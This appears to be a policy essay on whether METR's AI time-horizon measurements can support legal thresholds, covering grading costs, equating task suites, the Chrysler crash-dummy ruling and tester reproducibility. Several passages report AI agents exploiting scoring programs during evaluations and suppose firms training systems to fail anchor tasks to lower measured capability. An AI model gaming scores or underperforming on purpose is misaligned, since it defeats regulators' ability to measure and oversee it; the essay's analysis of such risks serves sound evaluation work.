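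Open-ended tasks leave more room to measure strong systems, but a person has to grade every attempt at a task like designing an evaluation. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its own researchers graded, and to score philosophical arguments, where the models did worse than people. Unlike a scoring program, which is paid for once, human graders must be paid again for every system. If grading an attempt takes two hours, 20 human-graded tasks with six runs each need 240 hours of expert time per system, and more if two people grade each attempt independently, as a court would probably expect.

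Leaving out judgment makes the measured time horizon overstate how well AI systems do ordinary work. According to Newsroom America's summary, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and maths because a program can check the answers. The firm could rightly point out that a suite of checkable tasks therefore covers the work on which AI improves fastest.

### Is there such a thing as a month-long task?

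Some people doubt that tasks this long are a meaningful unit. METR counts a task as long only if people can't easily divide it into independent pieces. An hour spent debugging one failing test qualifies, because splitting the work between people wouldn't help. But Cotra argues that human projects become easier to divide as they get longer. A team can split a month of software work by writing a design document and assigning the checkout page to one person and the inventory panel to another, and it may well finish sooner.

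If month-long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, a system that reliably does 80-hour tasks could do projects of almost any size, with some copies managing and others doing the work. Time horizons would then rise sharply once they passed a few weeks. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project into pieces that people can do without seeing the whole could itself be a two-month task. Her METR colleague Tom Cunningham has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

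A statute would have to choose between the two definitions, because they can give very different answers. A project that takes one person 167 hours and a team of five 40 hours is over a 100-hour threshold in single-person hours and under it in team time. Single-person hours are the better choice, because METR already measures them and using team time would multiply the cost of baselining by the size of the team. But the custodian would need a way to test whether a task can be divided among several people. It could ask two independent engineers to plan a split for each candidate task, and reject the task if the longest piece would take less than, say, a quarter of the total time.

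### Cheaper ways to get a human time

The custodian could use fewer baseliners if it had another source of evidence on how long a task takes. All such sources cost less than baseliners, but each has weaknesses that a firm's lawyers could attack.

**Expert estimates.** Five experts could estimate how long 60 tasks take by each studying every task for eight hours. This would cost $360,000 at $150 an hour, compared with $12 million for timing people on month-long tasks at the same rate. Estimates have larger errors than timings, and these errors inflate the strongest systems' 50% horizons and shorten 80% horizons, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to 50% longer. Estimates mattered little in METR's 2025 data because AI systems hardly ever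 solved the long tasks that lacked timings, but they matter a lot now that Opus 4.6 has solved most of the longest tasks in the January suite at least once.

Task writers who are paid more for longer tasks also have a reason to overestimate how long they take, which lengthens horizons and could push a system over a ceiling. The custodian can reduce this bias by paying other people to make the estimates, and by giving them some unfamiliar tasks whose times are already known. If their estimates for those tasks are 30% too long on average, the custodian can correct the other estimates by the same factor. A court could accept that more easily than an expert's unsupported opinion, but the correction would be measured on week-long tasks and applied to month-long ones.

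**Recorded development time.** Existing software projects often have records of how long they took, and these records are better evidence because nobody made them with a lawsuit in mind. MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs, shows how such projects can become tasks with precise, checkable answers. However, the recorded time includes meetings, changes of plan and features that the team later threw away. Rebuilding a finished program skips these, so the recorded time is likely to be far too long for the task the AI system attempts.

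Rebuilding also seems to suit AI systems especially well. METR has suggested that agents do better on MirrorCode than on METR's own suite because the specifications are so precise, or because AI companies already train on similar tasks. Cotra wrote in March 2026 that agents already seemed to have horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, while Opus 4.6's measured horizon on METR's suite was 12 hours. A custodian that filled the long end of its suite with rebuilding tasks could therefore lengthen a system's measured horizon severalfold without any change in the system. It would have to time some people on rebuilding, and either keep such tasks to a fixed share of every test form or set a separate threshold for them.

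**Timing the parts.** The custodian could cut a 160-hour task into ten parts of 16 hours, give each part to a different person and add up the times. People can work on the parts at the same time, so the timing takes days instead of a month, and a failed attempt wastes 16 hours instead of 160. The total is also more precise. If people vary as much as METR found, the standard deviation of one person's time for a whole task is about 90% of the mean, while for the sum of ten independent parts it would be about 29%.

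But the sum leaves out the work of planning the split and joining the pieces, which makes it too low, and it includes the time ten people each spend learning the project from nothing, which makes it too high. Nobody knows which error is larger. The bigger objection is that the method works best on tasks that divide cleanly, which aren't long tasks under METR's definition. A firm could argue that any task suitable for timing in parts should count as 16 hours. I would use this method only where a few people had also done the whole task, and I expect a court would want the same.

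*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates human completion times for new tasks from AI results, without timing any people on them. It models the chance that system i solves task j as σ(a_j × (θ_i − d_j)), where θ_i is the system's ability, d_j is the task's difficulty and a_j is how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. On tasks with known human times, difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so the fitted line gives a human time for any new task that enough AI systems have attempted. The method reproduces METR's exponential trend, with a doubling time of about six months.

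The line fits well enough above half an hour in Nguyen and Fithian's refit, but they recommend checking it again as suites add longer tasks. A task that no system has solved can be measured only as "hard", so *BRIDGE* helps least with new tasks that current systems can't solve.

For a legal test, the circularity is a bigger problem than the error. If AI companies all train on a kind of work and their systems get better at it, the tasks look easier and the inferred human times shrink. The measurement would then miss some of the progress that the law is meant to detect. A firm could also argue that its competitors' results had set the length of the tasks it failed or passed. *BRIDGE* could still help identify tasks to recheck before anyone relies on them, such as a task whose inferred time is ten times its measured time.

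Another shortcut is to ask a language model how long a person would take. *WeirdML time horizons*, a LessWrong post, did this for a set of machine-learning tasks and got a doubling time of about five months. The post notes that it is hard to tell how much of one pattern in the results is real and how much comes from the model's estimates. The plausible doubling time is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because getting every human time wrong by the same factor would not change it. In court, the estimates would be open to challenge whether they came from the firm's own model or a rival's.

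AI would help the custodian more with engineering than with estimating how long tasks take. It can write the supporting code, try many solutions against the scoring program and look for correct solutions that the program rejects. It can't yet be relied on to design the tests, since METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The custodian would have to run an open model on its own machines to keep draft tasks away from developers.

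The savings would be modest anyway. In METR's pilot, people working with Fable 5 were about 1.8 times as fast as people working with Opus 4.6. If AI sped up the custodian's writing and checking of month-long tasks by a similar amount, that work would cost about $1.1 million instead of $2 million, but timing people would still cost $8 million. Faster writing might save a month or two, which matters more to the custodian than the money. The custodian could use that time to get people started on the longest tasks, which should go first because each failed attempt adds another month.

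## When the tasks are replaced, how can results stay comparable?

Each time a custodian introduces a new form (a new version of its suite), some systems' measured horizons will change even though the systems haven't. Exam boards correct for similar changes with equating, a statistical adjustment that puts results from different forms on one scale. Time horizons may need equating too, even though they are measured in hours and an hour is the same length on every form.

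### Why hours are not enough

A time horizon is measured in the hours that particular people take on particular tasks, and both the people and the tasks can change. Suppose a custodian times people perfectly and builds two forms entirely from 8-hour tasks. One form has many optimisation problems, and a system passes 70% of its tasks. The other has more debugging in unfamiliar code, and the same system passes 40%. With the slope used earlier (b = 0.6), the system's horizon is about 21 hours on the first form and 5 hours on the second, even though the timings are correct.

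Real differences between kinds of work can be much larger. METR warned in January 2026 that horizons for visual computer use, where a system works from images of the screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter. Two months later, METR said that the choice of tasks was the most important source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in either direction. In the same analysis, removing the roughly 15% of its tasks that were public cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning problems in RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

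The baseliners and the software that runs the tests change too. A new form usually changes all of these at once, which makes it hard to tell why a time horizon rose or fell.

### METR's change of suite in January 2026

METR's move from its original suite, Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1.0), to Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1) is the best-documented change of task suite so far. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or a system could easily cheat. The new suite has 228 tasks, including 102 of the original 170 in unchanged form. The number of tasks of 8 hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own testing software, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

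METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. These are some of the results, in minutes:

| Model | TH1.0 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

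No single percentage would convert the old results into the new ones, because the weak models' time horizons fell and the strong models' rose. Limits set relative to a reference model have the same problem, although they cancel out a constant error in the human times. Opus 4.5 had 2.1 times the horizon of GPT-5 on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one. A rule covering any system with more than twice GPT-5's horizon would have covered Opus 4.5 only until January.

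The new figures generally lie within the old confidence intervals, but this is weak reassurance because those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, while most of the tasks in TH1.1 came from TH1.0. METR partly acknowledges this. The new suite made the measurements more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on the old suite and 2.3 times on the new one.

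The change also shortened the measured doubling time of horizons for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131. If a law had barred horizons from doubling in less than 150 days, the industry would have been in violation under the new tasks but not the old ones.

*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, read the update as confirming that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It warned that the speed-up could be an artifact of the tasks METR chose, but found a similar one in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many other benchmarks. METR's figures suggest that the new tasks explain only part of the speed-up. For models released since 2024, horizons doubled every 109 days on the old suite and every 89 days on the new one, which is growth of about tenfold and seventeenfold a year. So the acceleration was probably real, but a regulator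 enforcing a limit on growth would still have had to choose between the two rates.

METR tried to separate the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks by running some models on both. For o3 the horizons were:

| | Vivaria (old software) | Inspect (new software) |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% with the old software and by 53% with the new. METR concluded that the change of software accounted for a relatively small share of the overall changes, which is consistent with its results on the new tasks. But on the old tasks, o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher with Vivaria, the old software, so a custodian would be wise not to change its tasks and software at the same time.

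For the long-run trend, METR kept the TH1.0 figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and joined them to the TH1.1 figures for later models. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before, partly because both trend lines start from the same three points. METR didn't adjust the old figures, and its results page shows the two suites as separate series. In September 2026 the page's FAQ still gave GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, the TH1.0 figure, although METR had put it at 3 hours 34 minutes on TH1.1. A statute that relies on these measurements has to specify which figure counts.

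### What equating requires

Exam boards treat scores from two forms of a test as interchangeable only under strict conditions. Both forms must measure the same skill about equally precisely. The conversion between their scores, called equating, must be the same for every group of candidates, and converting a score to the other form and back must return the original score. It must also make no difference to any candidate which form they take. Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at ETS, showed that real tests can't fully meet this last condition unless the forms are so alike that they don't need equating. In practice, exam boards write parallel forms and use equating to correct the small differences that remain.

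The most direct way to convert scores between two forms of an exam is to give both to the same people, but few candidates want to take an exam twice, and those who do get practice from the first attempt. When different groups take the two forms, exam boards usually include some of the same questions in both. If this year's candidates do better than last year's on these common questions, called the anchor, they are probably stronger, so the board attributes only the rest of the change in scores to the new form. A common rule of thumb is that the anchor should be at least a fifth of the test, with the same mix of topics and difficulty as the whole.

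The custodian can compare the old and new forms directly by running the same AI models on both, as METR did. A model doesn't tire, and it retains nothing from the first form unless its developer trains it on those tasks before the second. The comparison shows the combined effect of the new tasks, the new human times and any new software, but not whether the new baseliners are faster than the old ones. To measure that, the custodian needs anchor tasks that both groups of people have attempted. The new baseliners must not have seen the anchors before, because people are faster the second time they do a task.

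Item-response theory, the statistical approach behind *BRIDGE*, provides a standard way to link the forms. As in *BRIDGE*, each system has an ability θ and each task a difficulty on the same scale. That scale has no natural zero or unit, so fitting each form separately produces two scales, related by

θ_old = A × θ_new + B

Each anchor task has a difficulty on both the old and new scales. The custodian calculates A by dividing the standard deviation of the old difficulties by the standard deviation of the new ones, and B by subtracting A times the new mean from the old mean. It then converts the result of every system it measures on the new form to the old scale by multiplying by A and adding B.

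This method can link systems' abilities across forms without any human times. Nguyen and Fithian estimated such abilities from METR's data and found that, once rescaled, they were almost identical to METR's published horizons. A custodian could therefore link abilities from each form to the next and convert them to hours with a formula fixed when the law took effect. Changes among the baseliners would then not affect the threshold. But the hours would gradually stop reflecting how long the work takes people, and the formula would be unreliable for tasks much longer than those used to derive it.

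### An example in hours

If the new baseliners differ from the old ones only in speed, the adjustment is simple. It is easiest in log₂ hours, where each increase of 1 doubles the time. Suppose the anchor tasks averaged 3.0 with the old group and 2.5 with the new, faster group, and the law bans systems with horizons over 20 hours.

| | log₂ hours | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor tasks, old baseliners | 3.0 | 8.0 |
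| Anchor tasks, new baseliners | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| System's horizon on the new form | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Same horizon on the old scale | 4.0 + (3.0 − 2.5) = 4.5 | 22.6 |
| Legal threshold | 4.32 | 20.0 |

Work that takes the new group 16 hours would have taken the old group about 22.6, so the system is over the threshold, but only after equating. Equating can also help a firm. If the new group had been slower by the same factor, a system with a horizon of 24 hours on the new form would have a horizon of 17 hours on the old scale and stay legal.

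The firm would reply that the statute specifies 20 hours of skilled work and that the new baseliners are skilled. This would be a good argument unless the statute defined its hours on the scale of a named base form. The statute should do so, because otherwise the custodian could change the legal threshold by hiring different baseliners.

The size of the adjustment is uncertain. METR's estimate of how much people's times vary corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1 on this scale. With ten anchor tasks and three successful timings of each task in each group, the standard error of the adjustment is about 0.29. The true difference between the groups could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 1.1, so the custodian couldn't be confident that the groups differed. To be 95% confident that the system in the example was over 20 hours, the custodian would need about 300 successful timings from each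 group, even if it knew the system's result on the new form exactly. At $100 an hour, with half of all attempts failing, timing the new group would cost at least $340,000.

For a single system, this uncertainty is small compared with that of the measurement itself. Opus 4.5's interval on TH1.1 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and linking forms through 40 anchor tasks with three timings each would widen such an interval by only about 4%. But an error in the link shifts the results of every system measured on the new form in the same direction. Errors also build up when the custodian links each form only to the one before. After five changes with 40 anchors each, the total error could be a factor of about 1.5 either way. Exam boards slow this by linking a new form to two or more earlier ones, and a custodian could do the same.

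### Anchors that change

A link is reliable only if the anchor tasks have stayed the same. Suppose nine out of ten anchors took the new group 0.5 less on the log₂ scale, as in the example, but one took 1.5 more because a website with essential documentation had closed. The average difference falls from 0.5 to 0.3, which puts the system at 4.3, or 19.7 hours, and makes it legal again only because the website closed.

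Exam boards check for this by comparing each anchor's difficulty on the two forms and removing any that have moved much more than the rest. Using the median difference also helps, since it would still be 0.5 here. Whichever rule the custodian uses, it has to publish that rule before seeing the data, because dropping one task can determine whether a product stays on sale.

Repairing a task also disqualifies it as an anchor, since people and systems may find the repaired version easier or harder. METR could not have used its 53 revised tasks as anchors to equate its two suites. Even the 102 unchanged tasks would have needed fresh timings from new baseliners to show whether they differed from the original ones.

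An anchor can also seem easier because a developer has trained on it. Stored copies of older models help distinguish this from a change in the task, because a model whose training finished before a leak can't have learned from it. If the old model does no better on the anchors than it used to, but a new system does far better on them than on fresh tasks of the same length, a leak is a likely explanation. But a new system can also improve suddenly on a particular kind of problem, as Opus 4.6 did on RE-Bench, so the custodian should compare anchors only with fresh tasks of the same kind.

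### Reusing tasks without exposing them

The custodian has to reuse anchor tasks to link two forms, but each use exposes them. Exam boards tolerate some exposure because candidates' answers to the common questions provide the link. If a custodian copied this design, a firm subject to a ceiling on time horizons could train its system to fail the anchors. This would make the system look weak and the new tasks look easy, lowering the system's measured horizon. If several firms' results went into the link, one firm could shift its rivals' measured horizons too.

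The custodian can avoid this by never showing the anchors to the firms. It could link the tasks by running open models, which anyone can download, on its own computers, and link the hours by having new baseliners attempt the anchors. Each firm's system would attempt only tasks its developer hadn't seen. Exam boards can't do the same, because they can't keep a candidate unchanged and retest that person on every new form.

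A firm could object that a link based on open models doesn't apply to its own system. The objection has some force because the new suite raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by only 11%, though some of that difference is noise. The custodian could respond by using several reference models from different developers and publishing how much each one's horizon changed. If the changes differ widely, the custodian shouldn't claim to have equated the two suites. Open models also tend to be weaker than the best closed ones, so they provide little evidence about the longest tasks.

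Leaks through the people who attempt the tasks are harder to prevent. Getting three successful timings on each of 40 anchors takes about 240 attempts if half fail, so 120 to 240 people would see an anchor at every change of form. The custodian could retire a quarter of the anchors each time, which would also supply tasks to publish. Another option is to reuse people instead of tasks. Some of the old baseliners could attempt new tasks alongside the new group, and the difference in speed between the groups would link their results without anyone seeing an old task. However, the returning people would have another year of experience, and those who agree to return may not be typical.

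### When the new tasks are longer

True equating works only between forms of about the same difficulty, so it can't link a form with much longer tasks to an older one. The closest equivalent in education is vertical scaling, which puts tests for nine-year-olds and twelve-year-olds on one scale through questions that both groups can reasonably attempt. The results show roughly how much children progress, but the two tests aren't interchangeable. If the forms also cover different kinds of work, the custodian can only publish a table of roughly corresponding results, like the one US colleges use to compare SAT and ACT scores.

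Suppose the old form has tasks of 1 to 30 hours and the new one has tasks of 10 to 160 hours. The custodian can link them through the tasks of 10 to 30 hours. But a system with a 100-hour horizon would pass most of the old form's tasks, so its horizon on the old scale would be almost entirely an extrapolation. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the relationship between human time and AI difficulty found in today's suite. METR notes that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human work needs collaboration, so longer tasks will probably also differ in kind.

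Even when METR modestly lengthened its suite in January 2026, it did not equate the old and new versions. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it accepted a slight change in what it was measuring to get a better suite.

The switch to the TH2 suite in November 2026 went further, because its tasks are much longer and more open-ended. METR still released the results as an updated version of the same plot, according to Newsroom America. A continuous plot is useful for following progress, but no statistical method can make such different tasks interchangeable. A similar trend doesn't prove that the scale is the same, either. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, longer than the 89 days METR had calculated in January for models since 2024. The difference could come from the new tasks, the period covered or a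 real change in the pace of progress.

Results are easier to keep comparable under a law with a fixed threshold, because the custodian can keep the same range of task lengths and the same mix of work on every form, as equating requires. If the law instead limits the growth of the strongest systems, the tasks have to get longer, and the best available link between the old and new forms is a vertical scale. The regulator should then set a new limit for the longer form and publish the conversion for information only, because a firm shouldn't lose its market over a curve fitted to 30-hour tasks and extrapolated to 100 hours.

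### Systems cleared under an older form

Suppose the threshold is 20 hours, and a firm's system was cleared with a horizon of 18 hours. If the next form raises the system's measured horizon by 55%, as METR's new suite did for GPT-5, the same system would measure about 28 hours. The law could cancel every clearance whenever the form changes, but firms would then have to plan for a ban that depended on the custodian's choice of tasks. Letting old clearances stand forever would be unfair to a rival whose equally capable system was measured a month later and banned. Firms would also hurry to be measured before a change they expected to raise their results.

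A compromise is to keep the clearance for that exact version of the system and measure every substantially updated version on the current form. Frontier systems change often enough that few old clearances would matter for long. The regulator should be able to reopen a clearance early if it finds that the old form was defective, for example because broken scoring programs had rejected correct answers, or if the equated result exceeds the threshold by more than the combined error of the measurement and the link. A firm whose system was over the threshold on the old form should have the same right to a new measurement. A duty to report costs a firm little, so the new form could apply to it from the day the form comes into use.

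During the changeover, the custodian could run both forms for a few months and decide each case on the old one. Firms would then gain nothing by rushing, and the custodian would learn how the link performs on the newest systems. But those firms' computers would receive the new tasks before the tasks counted, so the custodian would have to hold back part of the new form.

Rerunning old systems is a good check but isn't always possible. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some were no longer publicly available, some needed major changes to the scaffold, and others were too far behind the leading models to matter for the trend. It ran two models, a version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks with the old software before their developer withdrew them. A law could require firms to keep a working copy of every measured system for several years. But each rerun of a closed model would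 expose new tasks to its developer, so the custodian would do better to rerun closed models only on tasks it is about to retire and use open models for routine checks.

Changes to the analysis are much easier to apply to old systems, because the custodian needs only the stored results. When METR corrected its curve fitting in March 2026, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. A fall that large would take a system banned at 22 hours down to 17.6. The custodian should recalculate all earlier results as soon as it makes such a correction, and any wrongly banned system should be cleared without a new test.

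## Would two testers get the same number?

Even if a custodian kept its tasks, baseliners and software unchanged for years, a second competent tester might not be able to reproduce the time horizon it reported. A US court dealt with a similar problem in 1972, when car makers challenged a safety rule partly because of its crash-test dummy.

### The crash-test dummy case

The rule, Standard 208, required new cars to protect people in a crash even if they did nothing to protect themselves, which in practice meant airbags. A tester would crash the car with dummies inside and read the forces from instruments in the dummies. Chrysler, Ford, American Motors and others asked a federal appeals court to strike the rule down, and in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972) the Sixth Circuit ruled for them because of the dummy. The judges accepted that the government could make firms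 develop technology that didn't exist yet, and that it had enough evidence to require automatic protection. But the safety act of 1966 required every standard to be "stated in objective terms", and the judges found that the testing part of this one wasn't.

The court took "objective" to mean that a test can produce identical results under identical conditions, that a rational procedure can decisively demonstrate the result, and that compliance depends on instrument readings, not on anyone's opinion. The dummy's specification allowed any neck from very stiff to very flexible, and the neck's stiffness changed the forces on the head. It also left so much latitude in the chest and head that two dummies could both meet it and give quite different readings. A manufacturer could therefore pass its own test and then fail the government's with the same car.

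The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) replied that a better dummy specification would follow, and that it wouldn't hold a failed government test against a firm if the dummies had caused the difference in results. The court called the second assurance "illusory", because officials would have to decide for themselves what had caused the difference. It told NHTSA to write specifications that would ensure "comparable results among testing agencies", and to delay the automatic-protection requirement until a reasonable time after it had done so.

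An AI regulator that adopted METR's method as it stands would be open to the same criticism. The engineers who wrote the dummy specification intended it for research, and their committee warned that it was only a guide. METR also designed its method for research, and one of the method's main authors wrote in a January 2026 METR note that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

Judge William Miller dissented on this point. He thought that the injury limits had to be objective but the method of checking them didn't, and that the government shouldn't have to perfect the test alone. He also warned that the ruling would indefinitely postpone a device that could save lives. By his reasoning, a 40-hour threshold would be objective enough, and the regulator could improve its measurements over time. The majority's view better protects a firm facing a ban, but Miller's worry about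 delay is serious because AI systems are improving so fast.

The ruling came from one appeals court and depended on the wording of one statute. If an AI law didn't require an "objective" test, a court would probably ask only whether the regulator had acted reasonably. Legislators can therefore choose how strict to make the test requirement. A faulty instrument can also put more than one rule in doubt. Ford went back to the Sixth Circuit to ask what the decision meant for later amendments to the same standard.

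NHTSA fixed the dummy by creating a separate set of specifications for it in 1973, according to Rhule, whose later crash-test paper summarizes the court's first requirement as repeatability and reproducibility. The rule itself still "foundered both in the courts and in Congress", the D.C. Circuit wrote in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, a later case about the rule's successor.

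The court never decided whether the dummy was a good stand-in for a human body, so a test can meet the court's standard and still measure the wrong thing. An AI test cannot give identical results every time, because a model's output is partly random. The closest workable requirement is that a second tester should get a result on the same side of the threshold with a stated probability.

### One measurement, step by step

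According to METR's results page, its procedure takes at least one to two weeks, although the thousand or so runs should in theory take about a day. Testers have to make choices throughout, and two testers could differ on any of them.

**Access.** The tester first connects to the model and learns how it behaves. For an open model, METR has to find a hosting company whose version runs stably and correctly. Two companies can serve the same model with different settings or at different numerical precision, so two testers may be measuring slightly different systems. A protocol could name the host, or give testers prompts with known outputs to check that they have the right model.

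**Scaffold.** METR then tries the model on its small development set, chooses a scaffold and changes it as needed to remove "spurious failures". The scaffolds include ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons and then acts, and the developers' own coding tools, such as Claude Code and Codex. One engineer may see a spurious failure where another sees a real weakness. A rule to use whichever scaffold scores highest on the development set would remove some of this discretion, but the set is small. Suppose it has 20 tasks with six runs each, and the model succeeds half the time on a third of the tasks and always succeeds or always fails on the rest. A scaffold that is really five percentage points better would then look worse at least one time in eleven, and more often if the two scaffolds suit different tasks.

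Each of the six runs has a limit on tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and on time. METR checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. It originally chose a limit of two million because that seemed too high to matter, but its staff acknowledged in 2025 that this might be out of date. METR doesn't report how long agents take because this varies greatly with the hosting company and the setup. A system on a busy server could run out of time on a task that it would finish on a quiet one. A legal protocol should therefore limit tokens or spending, with a time limit long enough to stop only runs that have hung.

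**Restarts.** When the software breaks or a task needs fixing, the tester has to decide which runs to repeat. It's natural to look harder for a technical fault in a failed run. If a tester repeats one in ten of a system's genuine failures, a 50% success rate becomes 52.5%. With the slope from the earlier examples (b = 0.6), that lengthens the measured horizon by about 12%. The custodian can prevent this by listing the error messages that justify a restart and applying the list to successful runs too.

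**Review for cheating.** METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs that may have exploited the scoring. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide on any score changes. This step would worry the *Chrysler* court most, because it depends on human opinion and can change the result greatly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

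Less extreme cases can also change the measured horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary summary, reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Suppose a system has an apparent horizon of 10 hours, and removing 16% of its successes cuts its success rate on tasks of that length from 50% to 42%. If its log-odds of success fall by the same amount at other lengths, its horizon falls to 6.9 hours. A second laboratory whose reviewers caught only half of the cheating would report 8.3 hours.

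Two laboratories could measure how well their reviewers agree by having them judge the same flagged runs. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading, because if each laboratory marks 20% of the runs as cheating, they will agree on 68% by chance. If they agree on 90%, the usual correction (Cohen's kappa) gives (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69, or about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The custodian could publish the kappa without revealing any task.

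### How much would chance alone matter?

Two testers who use the same tasks should agree much more closely than METR's wide confidence intervals suggest, because those intervals also allow for a different draw of tasks. The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that Cotra gives for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore much wider than the spread to expect around the estimate of about 12 hours if a second laboratory used the same tasks.

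AI systems are fairly consistent on any one task. Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's runs on a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas a model that treats runs as independent predicts about 60%. Extra runs on the same task therefore add less information than they seem to, but a second tester should mostly see the same successes and failures.

A rough calculation shows how large the difference is. Suppose 60 tasks have about the same length as a system's horizon, and that the system always solves a third of them, never solves a third and has even odds on the rest. Two testers who each make six runs per task would get horizons that typically differ by about 10%. If each tester instead drew 60 different tasks of the same kind, the typical difference would be about 43%. (Both figures are one standard deviation of the gap and assume the same slope as before.)

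This favours one shared suite over letting several laboratories build their own. It also means that close agreement between testers who share a suite is weak evidence that the suite fairly samples the work the law describes.

### Same data, different analysis

The last step is fitting the curve. Outsiders can reproduce this step from METR's published code and results, and several have. But they dispute METR's choice of curve.

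Until March 2026, METR's program penalized steepness when fitting curves to the data, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong system solves nearly all of the short tasks, so a shallower curve still starts high but falls to 50% only at longer tasks, which lengthens the horizon. For weak systems, the penalty tended to shorten it. Correcting this mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. According to Metavert, Opus 4.6 went from about 14.5 hours to 12.0.

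In the METR research note that explains this mistake, Barry also tested choices that weren't mistakes. The standard curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. If the curve gives a system a 99.9% chance on a trivial task and the system fails, the fit is penalised about ten times as heavily as for a failure on a task with even odds. The fitting program flattens the whole curve to reduce the penalty. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's data so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which is better than its real results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon almost doubled.

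A few software glitches on two-minute tasks at one laboratory could add hours to a system's horizon, which is a bad property for a legal measurement. A firm subject to a ceiling on the 50% horizon could also shorten its system's measured horizon by making the system more reliable on trivial tasks.

Barry tried about ten alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and simple averages over tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. The table below shows results for four of these curves, with and without Barry's attempt to remove the effect of errors in the human times. Except for METR's own figure, the values in the middle column are approximate because they are calculated from the percentage changes Barry reports.

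| Curve fitted to the Opus 4.6 results | 50% horizon | With noise correction |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope for each system (METR's standard) | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Logistic, one slope shared by all systems | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Logistic, success never above 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Weibull, a curve from survival analysis | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |

With a 10-hour threshold, METR's standard curve puts the model over the limit and the shared-slope curve puts it under. The shared-slope curve best predicted results on groups of tasks that Barry had left out of the fit, so a firm could make a decent case for using it. The corrected figures agree much more closely.

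A single fitted curve can give a misleading horizon even when nothing is wrong with the data. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon came from a curve that ran below the range the data supported for tasks of half an hour to two hours. Someone reading the success rates by eye would have put the horizon nearer two hours.

Nguyen and Fithian went further by dropping the assumption that a task gets steadily harder for AI with each doubling of human time. They refitted results for 26 systems on METR's 228 tasks, letting the data determine the shape of that relationship while keeping it the same for every system. Both of their models predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope curve on all twelve measures. Estimates changed most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, because difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.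 Some of these estimates moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

No legislature is likely to set a threshold of 15 minutes now, so this flat stretch matters little for the law, but a similar one at 40 hours would matter a great deal. Suppose two testers' success rates differ by three percentage points near the horizon. With the usual slope, their horizons differ by about 15%. If the curve is only a quarter as steep there, their horizons differ by about 74%. Checks on the standard model wouldn't detect such a stretch, according to Nguyen and Fithian, so the custodian should look for one near a proposed threshold before the legislature adopts it.

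Analysis is the easiest source of disagreement to remove, since a statute or regulation can name the curve and the code. Testers would then agree on the analysis, but the chosen curve could still be wrong. The regulator could reduce the harm from a bad choice by naming two or three curves in advance and treating a system as over the limit only if all of them place it over. Under that rule, the Opus 4.6 results wouldn't have crossed a 10-hour threshold.

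### Has anyone compared testers?

METR's results page lists only METR's own measurements. The closest METR has come to a comparison between laboratories was in January 2026, when it changed its testing software and ran some models with both the old and new programs. The measured horizon for o3 changed by up to 17%. METR used the same tasks and review habits both times, so two separate organisations would probably differ by more.

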